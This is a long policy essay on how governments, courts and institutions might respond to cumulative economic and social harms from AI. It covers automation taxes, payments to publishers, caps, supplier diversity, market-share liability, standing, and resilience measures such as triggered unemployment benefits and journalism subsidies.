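The standard economic objection to taxing automation goes back to Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that under certain conditions a government should not tax the machines and materials that firms use in production. Such a tax makes the economy produce less from the same resources. It is better to let firms produce as cheaply as they can, then tax incomes, profits or spending and compensate the people left worse off. A tax on automation would also apply to software that lets a nurse see more patients, and a country that adopted it alone might lose the work to its neighbours.

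The conditions are demanding, though. The government must be able to tax everything else freely, which no government can do, and the automation must not impose costs on outsiders. In the layoff model, it does impose them. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that taxing robots can be right while workers who are too old to change occupation are still in the labour force, but that the tax should fall to zero once those workers have left. Costinot and Werning calculated that the best tax rate on robots is between 1% and 3.7%, which is lower than most campaigners would want.

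A more modest argument is that existing taxes favour machines over workers. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. A firm may therefore replace a worker with a machine that is no cheaper before tax. This seems the most persuasive case for action, because a government can correct the imbalance by cutting payroll taxes on new hires or ending tax breaks for equipment, without defining automation or estimating a harm.

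In practice, an automation tax would probably fail because automation is hard to define. A call centre that answers 10% more calls with the same staff has automated something, but nobody can identify the task. South Korea's 2017 measure, which newspapers called the first robot tax, avoided the problem by reducing a tax deduction for investment in automation. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax the same year.

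Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that governments might take perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn each time someone uses a model. Revenue is easy to measure, so this would raise money reliably. It would be a poor corrective levy because the same rate would apply to the nurse's software and the call centre's chatbot, and a company that ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers would pay nothing.

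### Payments to publishers

Payments to publishers are a levy whose revenue goes to those who bear the loss. Australia and Canada have tried this with search engines and social media. Australia's 2021 law let the government force platforms into arbitration over what they owed for news, and Google and Meta signed private deals to avoid that. In 2024 Meta said it would not renew its deals. In Canada, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in August 2023, so it owed publishers nothing and they also lost the visitors those sites had sent them.

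In December 2024, Australia proposed a charge that large platforms would owe whether or not they carried news, and could reduce by making deals with publishers. This would remove the reward for blocking news. An AI company might find blocking harder anyway, since an assistant that couldn't discuss the news would be a worse product.

The amount owed would depend on the baseline used to count lost visits. At 1 cent per lost visit, the chatbot in the earlier EU example would owe €1.5 million a month if compared with a search engine without AI summaries, and half as much if compared with one that has them. A law would have to name the baseline, or the two sides would spend years in court over it.

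Payment per visit also rewards whatever attracts clicks. Canada divides Google's money mainly by how many journalists each outlet employs, which is closer to society's interest. Payment is hard to justify for a service that mostly sends readers to publishers, as news aggregators do.

If one publisher alone tried to protect itself by withdrawing its work from AI summaries, it would lose its citations, and the summaries would draw on a rival's article about the same event. Publishers face the same problem as the firms in the layoff model. This is the best argument for letting them bargain together, which competition law usually forbids.

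### Caps

A cap fixes the quantity and lets the cost adjust, while a levy does the reverse. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that the choice depends on how fast the harm rises. If each further unit does much the same damage, as is roughly the case with lost visits, a levy is safer, because a badly chosen cap could be very expensive. If the damage jumps at some point, as is more likely with a court near the limit of its capacity, a cap is safer, because a levy set slightly too low would let the total past that point.

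New York City capped ride-hailing in 2018 by freezing new licences for most vehicles. One extra car barely slows traffic, but tens of thousands of them fill the streets, and the freeze directly limited the total number. Drivers without a vehicle licence often had to rent a car from someone who had one, so part of the cost fell on people with little money.

Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead researcher. It introduced the cap, which is aimed partly at AI, after one person submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. The cap applies to each researcher, but it also limits the total because the number of eligible researchers grows slowly and the agency knows who they are. In 2023, when AI-written books were spreading, Amazon limited each account to three new self-published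 books a day. That limit is weaker because one person can try to open several accounts.

A court could set a similar cap for companies that file claims in bulk. It should be much more cautious with individuals, because a cap could block a tenant's valid claim along with frivolous ones. Capping job losses would require defining a tolerable total, which nobody has done, and dividing it between firms. New firms would have to buy permits to automate from existing ones.

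### Requiring more than one supplier

Many financial firms already depend on the same suppliers. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76% of financial firms in its survey used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. At least 33% must therefore use both OpenAI and Google, so the firms depend less on a single supplier than the 76% figure suggests. There is less variety in the cloud services beneath the models, where the three largest providers served more than 80% of the firms.

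A failure that affects many organizations at once can be costly. Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, cites losses of about $5.4 billion from a worldwide IT outage in July 2024. Canadian regulators use the outage as a case study of dependence on a few providers.

EU financial firms must assess how much they depend on any one technology supplier, but European rules do not require variety. In November 2025, the EU's financial supervisors named 19 suppliers to oversee directly. British law also allows the Treasury to designate critical suppliers.

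Requiring every bank to keep a second supplier would be another firm-level rule that does not address the total effect. If ten banks use supplier A and name supplier B as their backup, all ten comply. But if A fails, all ten will turn to B at once, and B may have spare capacity for only three. The supervisor has to review all the banks' backup plans together and either spread them across suppliers or make B reserve the capacity, which the banks would pay for.

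Shared errors need a different remedy from outages, because a backup doesn't help if nobody realises the main model is wrong. A supervisor could limit the share of a country's loan applications that any one model decides. Banks might get round the limit by buying from two vendors whose products run on the same underlying model, and even models from rival developers share many errors. As with hiring, forcing some banks to use a worse model could also backfire.

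Testing first would be cheaper. The supervisor could send the same 1,000 invented loan applications to every large bank each year and count the sound applications that all the banks refuse. If that number is close to what chance would produce, a diversity rule is unnecessary, even if many of the banks share a supplier.

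## Deciding who may act when no individual can prove injury

A levy, a cap or a rule on shared suppliers needs a legislature or regulator to act first. When neither does, people usually turn to the courts, which generally hear only claimants who can show that the defendant injured them. American federal courts, for instance, require "standing", meaning a concrete injury that the claimant can trace to the defendant and that a ruling could remedy. Cumulative harms seldom produce anyone who can meet these requirements.

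### Why private claims fail

In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha identifies three obstacles, the first of which is a knowledge gap. A job applicant rejected by a screening model may never learn that the employer used one. Someone who would have applied for an entry-level job that AI removed knows even less, because she never saw a vacancy.

Smuha's threshold problem arises when the harm to each person is smaller than the cost of challenging it. Suppose chatbots wrongly refuse refunds of €8 to five million customers. Together they lose €40 million, but hardly any of them would sue over €8.

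The egocentrism problem is that people accept a practice for private gain. Their consent can also weaken a case that someone else brings on their behalf. A woman might let a free assistant profile her political interests to get better article recommendations, and a campaign could use that profile to target similar people who never consented. She is not mainly to blame, though, and Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* that blaming individual users distracts from what companies and governments could change.

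A claimant who gets past all three still has to prove causation, and courts usually ask whether the loss would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. Suppose a newspaper will close if it loses 10% of its visits, and twenty AI products each remove 0.8% of the visits left by the others. Together they remove about 15%, so the paper closes. If any one product had not existed, the other nineteen would still have removed about 14%, so each company can truthfully say that the paper would have closed anyway.

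Courts have rejected a similar excuse in climate cases. In 2007 the US Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate emissions from new cars, although those cars produced only a small part of the world's emissions. In the *Urgenda* case of 2019, which Smuha mentions, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its emissions, despite the country's small share of the global total. Both defendants were governments, however, and neither had to pay damages. To make one AI company pay for a newspaper's closure, a court would have to go considerably further than these rulings did.

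Suing as a group helps in some cases. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) points out that some AI injuries are provable only from statistics about a group. Suppose a biased model rejects 1,000 qualified older applicants, and an unbiased one would have rejected 800 of them. The bias denied 200 people an interview, but nobody can tell which 200. Each applicant can show only a 20% chance that bias caused the rejection, but civil courts generally require more than 50%. Together they can prove that bias caused 200 rejections, and a court that accepted the statistics could divide the compensation among all 1,000.

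### Dividing damages by market share

American courts have one well-known way to help a claimant who can't say which company hurt her. Judith Sindell, the claimant in the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), developed a tumour that she blamed on her mother's use of DES, a drug sold to prevent miscarriages. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and a generation later nobody could tell which company's pills her mother had taken.

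The court started from an older case in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a man and one shot hit his eye. Nobody could tell whose shot it was, so the court made each hunter prove that it wasn't his or pay. That reasoning worked less well in *Sindell*, because only five of the 200 makers were still before the court and the responsible one might not be among them.

The court therefore used a company's share of DES sales to measure the chance that it was responsible. If a claimant sues companies that together sold a "substantial share" of the DES on the market, each has to pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proves that it could not have made the pills that caused the injury. One company had already left the case by showing that it made no DES until after Sindell was born.

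Suppose a court awards $1 million, and the claimant has sued companies with 40%, 25% and 15% of the market:

| Company | Market share | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | $400,000 |
| B | 25% | $250,000 |
| C | 15% | $150,000 |
| Makers she did not sue | 20% | Nothing |

She receives $800,000 and bears the other $200,000 herself. In 1988 the Supreme Court of California refused to make any one company pay the whole sum or to scale up the payments to cover the missing makers. Scaling up would have cost company A $500,000. Suing only one modest seller doesn't work either, because the same court held in 1985 that a 10% share was not substantial.

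Company C may not have made the pills that caused this claimant's tumour, but the method is fairer over many cases. If 1,000 women have identical claims, C probably made the pills that injured about 150 of them, and paying 15% of every claim costs it the same as paying those 150 in full.

Justice Richardson, dissenting in *Sindell*, objected that claimants would always win on causation, because companies could not disprove it any more than claimants could prove it. He also objected that claimants could "pick and choose their targets". He was right that the rule can be unfair in a single case. Its overall fairness depends on many similar cases and reliable sales figures.

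### Would the method work for AI?

*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) includes market-share liability among the existing doctrines to consider for AI. Most cumulative harms from AI would fail its conditions, starting with the requirement that products be identical, since rival chatbots differ. *Beyond Market Share Liability* (2004) found that most courts had treated the doctrine as a solution for the drug DES alone and had refused to apply it to products that were not perfectly interchangeable.

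The article proposes extending proportional liability to products that differ, which would mean adjusting each company's share for risk. If chatbot A handles 60% of questions and chatbot B handles 40%, but B gives harmful answers three times as often, B produces two-thirds of the harmful answers (40 × 3 = 120, compared with 60 for A). A court would need both companies' error rates to make this adjustment.

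The closest AI parallel to DES is a freely downloadable model that hundreds of businesses run under their own brands. A person who took bad medical advice from one of these businesses' chatbots might not remember which one. But she could find out who developed the model, so she would probably sue the developer and not need to divide liability by market share.

The other conditions are harder to meet. Sindell accused the companies of selling a drug that they had failed to test properly. A company that correctly summarises the news has generally wronged nobody, even if a newspaper loses readers as a result. DES was also an established cause of a particular cancer in the daughters of women who took it. Nobody yet knows how much of the fall in junior hiring AI has caused, so a court wouldn't know what damages to divide.

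Market-share liability also solves a different problem from the one the newspaper faces. In the DES cases, a single maker had presumably caused each woman's whole injury, but no one knew which. The newspaper can name all twenty products, and because they did equal damage, a court could easily assign each company 5% of the damages. But the newspaper would first have to persuade the court to treat twenty lawful products as a joint wrong.

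Governments can avoid some of these questions by creating a fund. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) discusses two American models. Under the Superfund law, companies that contributed waste to a polluted site owe clean-up costs, and a company that wants to pay less must show why it should. The national vaccine injury fund makes about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury. An AI fund could similarly pay people who were plausibly injured by an AI system, even if no one knows which one. It would still need identifiable victims, so it wouldn't help a town whose residents no longer know what their council is doing.

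### Borrowing from environmental law

Smuha proposes to stop relying on victims to take action. Environmental law treats a clean environment as something society has an interest in protecting, whether or not anyone can prove a personal loss. She suggests borrowing three of its mechanisms for AI: impact assessments that the public can read and comment on, an independent body to monitor effects on society, and procedural rights for everyone.

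Her model for the procedural rights is the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that the EU and most European countries have joined. Under it, people can ask public authorities for environmental information without giving a reason. They can comment on plans and projects, and the authority must consider their comments and explain its decision. They can also ask a court to review a decision that violated these rights or broke environmental law.

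Smuha describes this last right as open to all members of society, but the treaty is somewhat narrower. Countries may limit some challenges to people with a "sufficient interest" or an impaired right. Environmental groups that meet national requirements automatically qualify, so a bird-protection society can challenge a motorway without owning land beside it.

Suppose a city wants to buy an AI system to decide housing benefits. Under Smuha's scheme, the city would first publish an assessment of the likely effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and invite comments. If it skipped the assessment, any resident could ask a court to intervene, including one who had never claimed a benefit. Independent auditors would check the system in use, and a public agency would track the combined effect of many such systems. Smuha concedes that the rule of law is harder to measure than an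 oil spill, but existing indices do so by breaking it into parts.

She was writing in 2021 about the first draft of the EU's AI Act, which gave the public no right to comment or complain. The final Act, passed in 2024, has adopted some of what she wanted:

| Remedy | What the final AI Act contains | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public impact assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it | A duty to consult the public or publish the full assessment; public authorities register a summary |
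| Independent monitoring | A panel of scientists can alert the AI Office to systemic risks from general-purpose models | An agency that must track AI's combined effects on society |
| Information | A public database lists many high-risk systems, and people can ask for an explanation of some decisions about themselves | A general right to see documents about systems that affect other people |
| Participation | An advisory forum includes civil-society groups | A right to comment on a particular system |
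| Complaint and court review | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national authority | A right for any member of the public to have a court review how a system came into use |

The assessments apply once the rules for high-risk systems do. Each one covers a single deployer's use of a single system, so the assessments share the main weakness of company safety frameworks.

The complaint right is the clearest improvement on the draft, because the person complaining doesn't need to have suffered any harm. Approved consumer groups can now also enforce the Act through the EU's system of collective lawsuits, and they don't have to prove that any consumer lost money to get an order stopping a breach. This largely solves the threshold problem for the €8 refunds, provided that the chatbots broke the Act. It does little for publishers or job applicants, who aren't suing as consumers.

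The Aarhus model also assumes that a public authority has made a decision that a court can review, but companies usually don't need approval to start using a chatbot. Smuha suggests exploring similar rights against private companies whose services have become part of the public sphere, such as social media. Extending the rights to these companies would be a much larger change than applying them to a city's benefit system.

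### Attorneys general

A government can also sue on the public's behalf. In the United States, state attorneys general often do this, and they can combine losses too small for individuals to pursue. They rely mainly on consumer-protection laws, which forbid unfair or deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance, a legal claim against anyone who unreasonably interferes with a right the public shares, for example by blocking a road.

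The opioid cases show how much such suits can achieve and how long they take. Cities and counties began suing drug makers in 2014, and many states followed. In 2022 three distributors and Johnson & Johnson finalised settlements worth up to $26 billion, most of it for treatment and prevention, with the distributors' payments spread across 18 years. Governments didn't have to show whose pills had reached which patient. But Oklahoma, which sued in 2017 and won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson in 2019, lost the whole award in 2021, when the state's supreme court held that public nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product. AI companies would surely make the same argument.

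The social media cases moved faster. Dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023, accusing it of harming children. *Meta Stares Down Trillion-Dollar Threat as Landmark Social Media Trial Begins* (Mekelburg, 2026) previewed the trial, and the two sides announced a settlement eight days into it. According to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), Meta settled the claims of 47 states by agreeing to pay about $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children. The payment is roughly a month of Meta's 2025 revenue.

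A private claimant had already won a case in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge let the award stand. Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The jury held two companies responsible for one person's injury, but she could identify both. The states' settlement was about 2,800 times as large as her award.

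These suits work best when officials can show that particular companies misled people or ignored a known danger. An attorney general could sue a hiring vendor that promised employers independent assessments while giving them all the same score for a given applicant. She would have a much weaker case against a hundred insurers that each honestly announced they were using AI to hire fewer beginners. Settlements also leave the law unclear, since no court rules on whether the companies were liable.

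### The gaps between Britain's regulators

Regulators can act sooner than courts if they have the power. Britain has at least 13 regulators whose work touches on AI and none dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, calls the law "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026). It expects some people to suffer harm and have nowhere to seek redress because no single body coordinates regulation. It also finds that powerful developers can pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to spot or prevent the harm.

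Suppose twenty employers use one model that keeps rejecting the same people. The data-protection regulator can ask how the model handled their information, and the equality regulator can ask whether it disadvantaged people of a particular race or sex. If the model instead undervalues unusual careers, neither regulator has an obvious reason to investigate. According to Computer Weekly, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the committee that employment and recruitment were among the areas with poor coverage.

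The committee adds in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that regulators can't test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones. The government's AI Security Institute tests models, but only if developers agree. The committee wants one independent regulator to monitor AI harms, receive concerns and punish wrongdoing. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations, including prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights and due diligence at every stage of the supply chain.

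Prior approval would give courts the official decision they need for a review, at least for high-risk systems. A single regulator could also notice that twenty employers use the same model. But the committee was investigating human rights, so its proposals would address the loss of jobs or of visits to news sites only indirectly. A new regulator would also need money and technical staff. Existing regulators told the committee they were short of resources, and new powers wouldn't give them more.

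### How far courts should go

Courts are badly placed to set policy for a whole economy because they hear from the parties to one dispute. If call-centre workers sued a chatbot developer, the court might not hear from customers who now get quicker answers, or from job seekers in another industry. Different courts could also set different rules for the same product. In *Sindell*, Richardson found no legal basis for dividing liability by market share unless a statute authorised it. Page's *Write This Down* offers a model statute for that purpose, which would at least let elected representatives decide when the method applies.

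But legislatures can be slow, and a lawsuit can produce evidence they lack. The American judge who refused to let publishers keep their work out of Google's AI products said he had too little evidence of harm. A claimant whose case survives its early stages can usually demand internal documents, perhaps including the company's own experiments on lost clicks.

One drawback of broad standing is that people can use it for purposes lawmakers never intended. In 2023 opponents of student housing in Berkeley persuaded a California appeals court that the university should have studied noise from students as an environmental effect. The legislature changed the law within months, but the lawsuit had already delayed the project. An AI company could similarly fund a friendly group to sue and delay a rival's product, and users would lose its benefits while the case continued.

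Narrow rules would reduce this risk. A law could give standing to established groups that disclose their funding, require them to file within a few weeks, and let a disputed system keep running unless the court saw a danger of serious harm. The court could order a missing assessment to be published or missing data to be collected, and award damages only for proven wrongs. A press-freedom group could then make a regulator count the visits lost because of thirty search products, but elected representatives would still decide how large a loss to allow.

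## Preparing institutions to absorb the effects

Rules and lawsuits can reduce some cumulative harms at the source, but a government can't easily recall a freely downloadable model that hundreds of businesses already run on their own computers. Goemans and colleagues point out that people can also make an existing model more capable at low cost, by giving it more computing time for each question or connecting it to better tools, and that the methods for doing so spread freely. They recommend complementing rules for developers with societal resilience, the capacity of institutions and people to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm.

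Suppose AI removes 100,000 entry-level openings, and each person who would have filled one spends six extra months out of work. Together they lose 50,000 years of work. A government could halve that loss by saving half of the openings, or by helping everyone find other work soon enough to cut the extra six months to three. The second approach doesn't require knowing which company's product removed which opening.

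### Avoid, defend and remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm to be expected from a given AI capability at a given level of use. They follow a chain from the use of an AI system to an initial harm and then to its wider impact, and sort adaptive measures by where they break it:

- Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely.
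- Defence stops the use from causing the initial harm.
- Remedy limits the damage once the initial harm has happened.

The framework might apply to entry-level customer service jobs as follows. Suppose 10,000 people a year normally find their first job in customer service, and AI removes 3,000 of those openings. Avoidance could be a payroll-tax cut for first-time workers that leads employers to keep 600 of the openings. Defence could be apprenticeships in trades short of staff, which take on another 900 people before they have been out of work for long. The remaining 1,500 people need a remedy, such as a weekly allowance and help finding work.

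The framework suits deliberate misuse better than cumulative harm. A law can forbid a harmful use such as forging an election recording, but an insurer that answers complaints with a chatbot is doing nothing wrong, which leaves fewer options for avoidance. For most cumulative harms, institutions must rely more on defence and remedy.

Bernardi and colleagues also describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, develops responses and puts them into practice. They see resilience as the ability to keep repeating this cycle. A labour agency that needs three years to complete one cycle will usually be responding to AI systems that employers have already replaced.

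### Measuring capacity, from countries to companies

Gandhi and colleagues' 2025 Societal Capacity Assessment Framework is a method for judging how well prepared a country is for a particular AI risk. It uses three groups of indicators. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as poor public health. Coping capacity covers resources for the immediate aftermath, such as emergency services, and adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as public policies. Gandhi and colleagues illustrated the method by applying it to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological risks in Australia.

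In August 2026, *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* adapted the method to companies that deploy AI agents. Of its 16 indicators, four concern vulnerability, including how widely a company deploys agents and how much the agents may do without approval. Another four concern coping, including whether customers can halt an agent and whether anyone repairs its errors. The other eight concern adaptation, including incident reports and outside testing.

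The researchers tried it on 21 public documents from Microsoft. They searched for 306 keywords, read the matches and kept 142 excerpts that fitted an indicator. For each indicator, they judged, among other things, whether the text was a commitment or an aspiration, and whether Microsoft kept responsibility or passed it to customers. They described the results in words and gave no overall score. Coverage was good where resilience helps to sell the product, as with security tools, and weaker where a commitment might cost money, as with emergency shutdowns or remedies for people harmed.

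The number of excerpts on a subject would be misleading as a score, because a company can write a great deal about a subject without promising anything. Risk thresholds had the most matching excerpts (25) and error remediation had the fourth most (15), yet the researchers found that commitments on red lines and on remedies for harmed people were among the weak points.

Nobody has yet tested whether two people coding the same documents would agree, or whether companies with better coverage have fewer incidents. None of the indicators measures effects on jobs or news. Deployment reach is the most useful indicator for cumulative harm, because a regulator could add it up across companies if they all reported it in the same unit.

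### Senator Wyden's bill

A trigger is a preset level of some measure at which a policy starts automatically. It lets a legislature decide before an emergency how it will respond, so help doesn't have to wait for a vote.

On 23 October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats released a bill to extend unemployment benefits when unemployment is high. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes this as doubling benefits to 52 weeks, which may understate it. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), the bill builds on an earlier one. That version has the same top step, but adds the 52 weeks to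 the 26 weeks of regular benefits, as the summary in the Office of Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) shows:

| Unemployment, three-month average | Extra weeks | Total with 26 regular weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.5% | 13 | 39 |
| 6.5% | 26 | 52 |
| 7.5% | 39 | 65 |
| 8.5% | 52 | 78 |

In the 2025 version, the first 13 weeks can also start if the national rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest three-month average in the preceding 12 months, or if at least 5% of the labour force is receiving unemployment benefits.

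National unemployment was 4% in November 2026, so it would have to more than double to reach the top step. Since monthly records began in 1948, it has reached that level in only four periods: the mid-1970s, the early 1980s, the years after the 2008 financial crisis and the first months of the pandemic.

The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*, a draft U.S. Senate bill from 2026, would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of regular unemployment benefits. The weekly payment would be at least 75% of a worker's average weekly pay in her best recent quarter, up to a state maximum of at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. Someone who earned $13,000 in that quarter, or $1,000 a week, would get at least $750 a week. If her state's average weekly wage were $1,200, the maximum would be at least $800, so she could receive the full $750.

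People who don't qualify for regular benefits, such as gig workers, could claim a separate jobseeker's allowance. The 2025 version set it at $250 a week for 26 weeks and covered people looking for a first job, who are most affected when employers stop hiring beginners. Workers displaced by technological change could also get "transition wages" while they retrain, for up to 26 more weeks, according to Blake.

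The federal government would pay the whole cost of extended benefits, which it now normally splits equally with the states. If a million people each drew $500 a week for 52 weeks, the cost would be $26 billion. Wyden has proposed taxing data centres to fund help for workers, but in a separate bill, so Congress could pass the benefits without the tax.

Blake thought the bill was unlikely to pass because Democrats lacked a Senate majority. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping job losses would require other policies even if the bill became law.

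### Late starts, false alarms and early stops

The United States has had a programme that automatically extends unemployment benefits since 1970. It now adds 13 or 20 weeks, depending on state law and economic conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*. The programme's history includes examples of automatic triggers going wrong.

Few states paid extended unemployment benefits in the first year of the recession that began in December 2007, partly because they had to cover half the cost and were reluctant to adopt the easier triggers that federal law allowed. Congress added emergency weeks of benefits in June 2008 and took over the full cost of extended benefits in February 2009. The Office of Senator Bennet (2024) complains that responding to severe downturns still requires an act of Congress.

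Wyden's top step would also have come late. The three-month average unemployment rate first passed 8.5% in April 2009, and the government published the April figures in May, 17 months after the recession began. Averaging causes part of the delay. If unemployment jumped from 4% to 6% in one month and stayed there, the three-month average would be 4.7%, then 5.3%, then 6%. It would cross 5.5% in the third month, and the public would learn of it in the fourth.

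The half-point rule reacts faster, because in the same example the average rises by 0.7 points in the first month. It would have started the first 13 weeks of extra benefits by the spring of 2008. But a faster trigger causes more false alarms. In July 2024 the three-month average was 0.53 points above its low of the previous year, and no recession followed. A false alarm costs fairly little here, since only people who have used up their regular benefits can draw the extra weeks. A false alarm would cost much more if the trigger also started a tax on automation or a freeze on new AI systems.

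Extended benefits can stop early because some rules require unemployment to keep rising. Under one existing trigger, the share of workers on benefits must be at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. If that share doubles from 3% to 6% and stays there, the state eventually fails the test because the earlier years' share is also 6%. A similar rule ended extended benefits in California in May 2012, when unemployment there was still about 11%. Wyden's 2025 version drops the 20% condition and lets people who have already started a claim finish it.

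Unemployment can also fall because people give up looking for work. The Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks* therefore proposes reducing benefits only if unemployment falls and the share of adults in their prime working years with a job also rises. For the first tier, that share would have to rise by 0.2 percentage points over three months.

### How a national average hides a large loss

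A trigger based on national unemployment can miss a disaster in one group. Suppose there are 3 million young office workers in a labour force of 170 million, and their unemployment rate jumps from 6% to 16%:

| Group | Labour force | Unemployed before | Unemployed after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young office workers | 3 million | 180,000 (6%) | 480,000 (16%) |
| Everyone else | 167 million | 6.68 million (4%) | 6.68 million (4%) |
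| Total | 170 million | 6.86 million (4.0%) | 7.16 million (4.2%) |

The national rate rises by less than 0.2 points, which is too little to activate any of the triggers. If nothing else changed, about a third of the young office workers would have to be unemployed to activate the half-point rule, and nearly nine in ten to activate the 5.5% trigger.

A trigger based on the group's own unemployment rate would be more sensitive but less reliable. The government's monthly household survey might reach about 1,000 of these 3 million people. If 6% of them were unemployed, sampling error alone could put the estimate between about 4.5% and 7.5%. A trigger set at a one-point rise would often go off when the group's unemployment had not risen.

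Payroll or tax records cover far more people. A state could use them, for instance, to start a hiring subsidy when the number of beginners hired fell 15% below a baseline for two quarters in a row. It wouldn't have to prove that AI caused the fall, because a young person without work needs help whatever the cause. Support triggered this way is therefore much easier to justify than a levy on automation, which depends on an accurate estimate of AI's effect.

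### Retraining and wage insurance

Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 for people who lost their jobs to imports, is the longest-running American experiment in helping workers through a particular economic change. Leibenluft (2026) presents the program's history as a warning in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*. To qualify, workers had to prove they had lost their jobs mainly because trade agreements had let in more imports. In more than six years, officials received 26 applications and approved none.

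In 1974, Congress loosened the eligibility test for Trade Adjustment Assistance, which supported workers who lost their jobs because of imports, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration was stricter, and the share of claims approved fell from 81% in 1980 to less than 15% in 1981 and 1982. The programme lapsed in 2022. Transition wages for people displaced by AI could easily run into the same problem because, unlike with ordinary unemployment benefits, somebody would have to decide whether AI caused each job loss.

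Trade assistance for workers may have worked better than its reputation suggests. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose cases happened to go to lenient officials with those whose cases went to strict ones. Workers who got the assistance, which included retraining, earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than similar workers who were refused, but by the end of that period their yearly pay was no higher.

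Results from other training programmes vary widely. A large randomised study of federally funded training for adults and dislocated workers found no gain in earnings over 30 months. Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of programmes that train people for jobs in one industry, usually with employers' help, and found earnings gains of about 12% to 34%. Those programmes screen their applicants carefully, so a government that opened them to everyone should expect smaller gains. It would also have to choose occupations that AI won't change before the course ends.

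Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when a new job pays less than their old one. The American version covered workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade, and paid half of the gap, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $48,000 a year to $38,000 would receive $5,000 a year. Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit and found that eligibility raised total earnings over four years by roughly a quarter, mainly because people returned to work sooner. A randomised Canadian trial in the 1990s found a much smaller effect on employment, so a new programme might not match the American result.

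None of this does much to address the decline in hiring of young workers, which is the harm with the best evidence so far. Leibenluft observes that adjustment programmes respond when people lose something they already had. A 22-year-old whom nobody hired has no former wage to insure and can't prove a layoff. An apprenticeship, a hiring subsidy or the jobseeker's allowance would help her more.

### Support for public-interest news

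Local reporting has measurable value even to people who never read it. Gao, Lee and Murphy found that after a local newspaper closed, local governments' borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points, probably because nobody was watching how officials spent the money. On $100 million of debt, a 0.1-point rise costs taxpayers $100,000 a year, which might cover a reporter's salary.

Subsidies for journalism may not produce reporting that people read. Hopkins and Gorton offered free online newspaper subscriptions to 2,529 people in Pennsylvania, and 44 accepted. They found little evidence that the offer changed people's political knowledge or participation. Low subscription prices are therefore unlikely to replace the visits that newspapers lose to AI summaries.

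Paying for reporters is more direct. Canada refunds 35% of a journalist's salary, up to C$29,750 a year. But most of the money may go to jobs that would have existed anyway. If publishers claim the maximum for 1,000 journalists and would have employed 900 of them without it, the government spends C$29.75 million to add 100 journalists, or almost C$300,000 each. That could still be worth it, but nobody can tell without a baseline. A government could get one by offering a new subsidy to randomly chosen towns first and comparing the number of original stories about local councils in those towns and in the others.

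### Is resilience the most neglected defence?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving fast. But they think its effects will arrive mostly at the speed at which people and organisations change, and they want governments to reform institutions now. If they are right, much of the opportunity to reduce harm lies with employers, courts and schools, and they should have some time to use it.

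*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which says that each organisation invests too little in resilience because the benefits are spread so widely. For example, a bank that trains its customers to recognise cloned voices also protects rival banks that didn't pay for the training.

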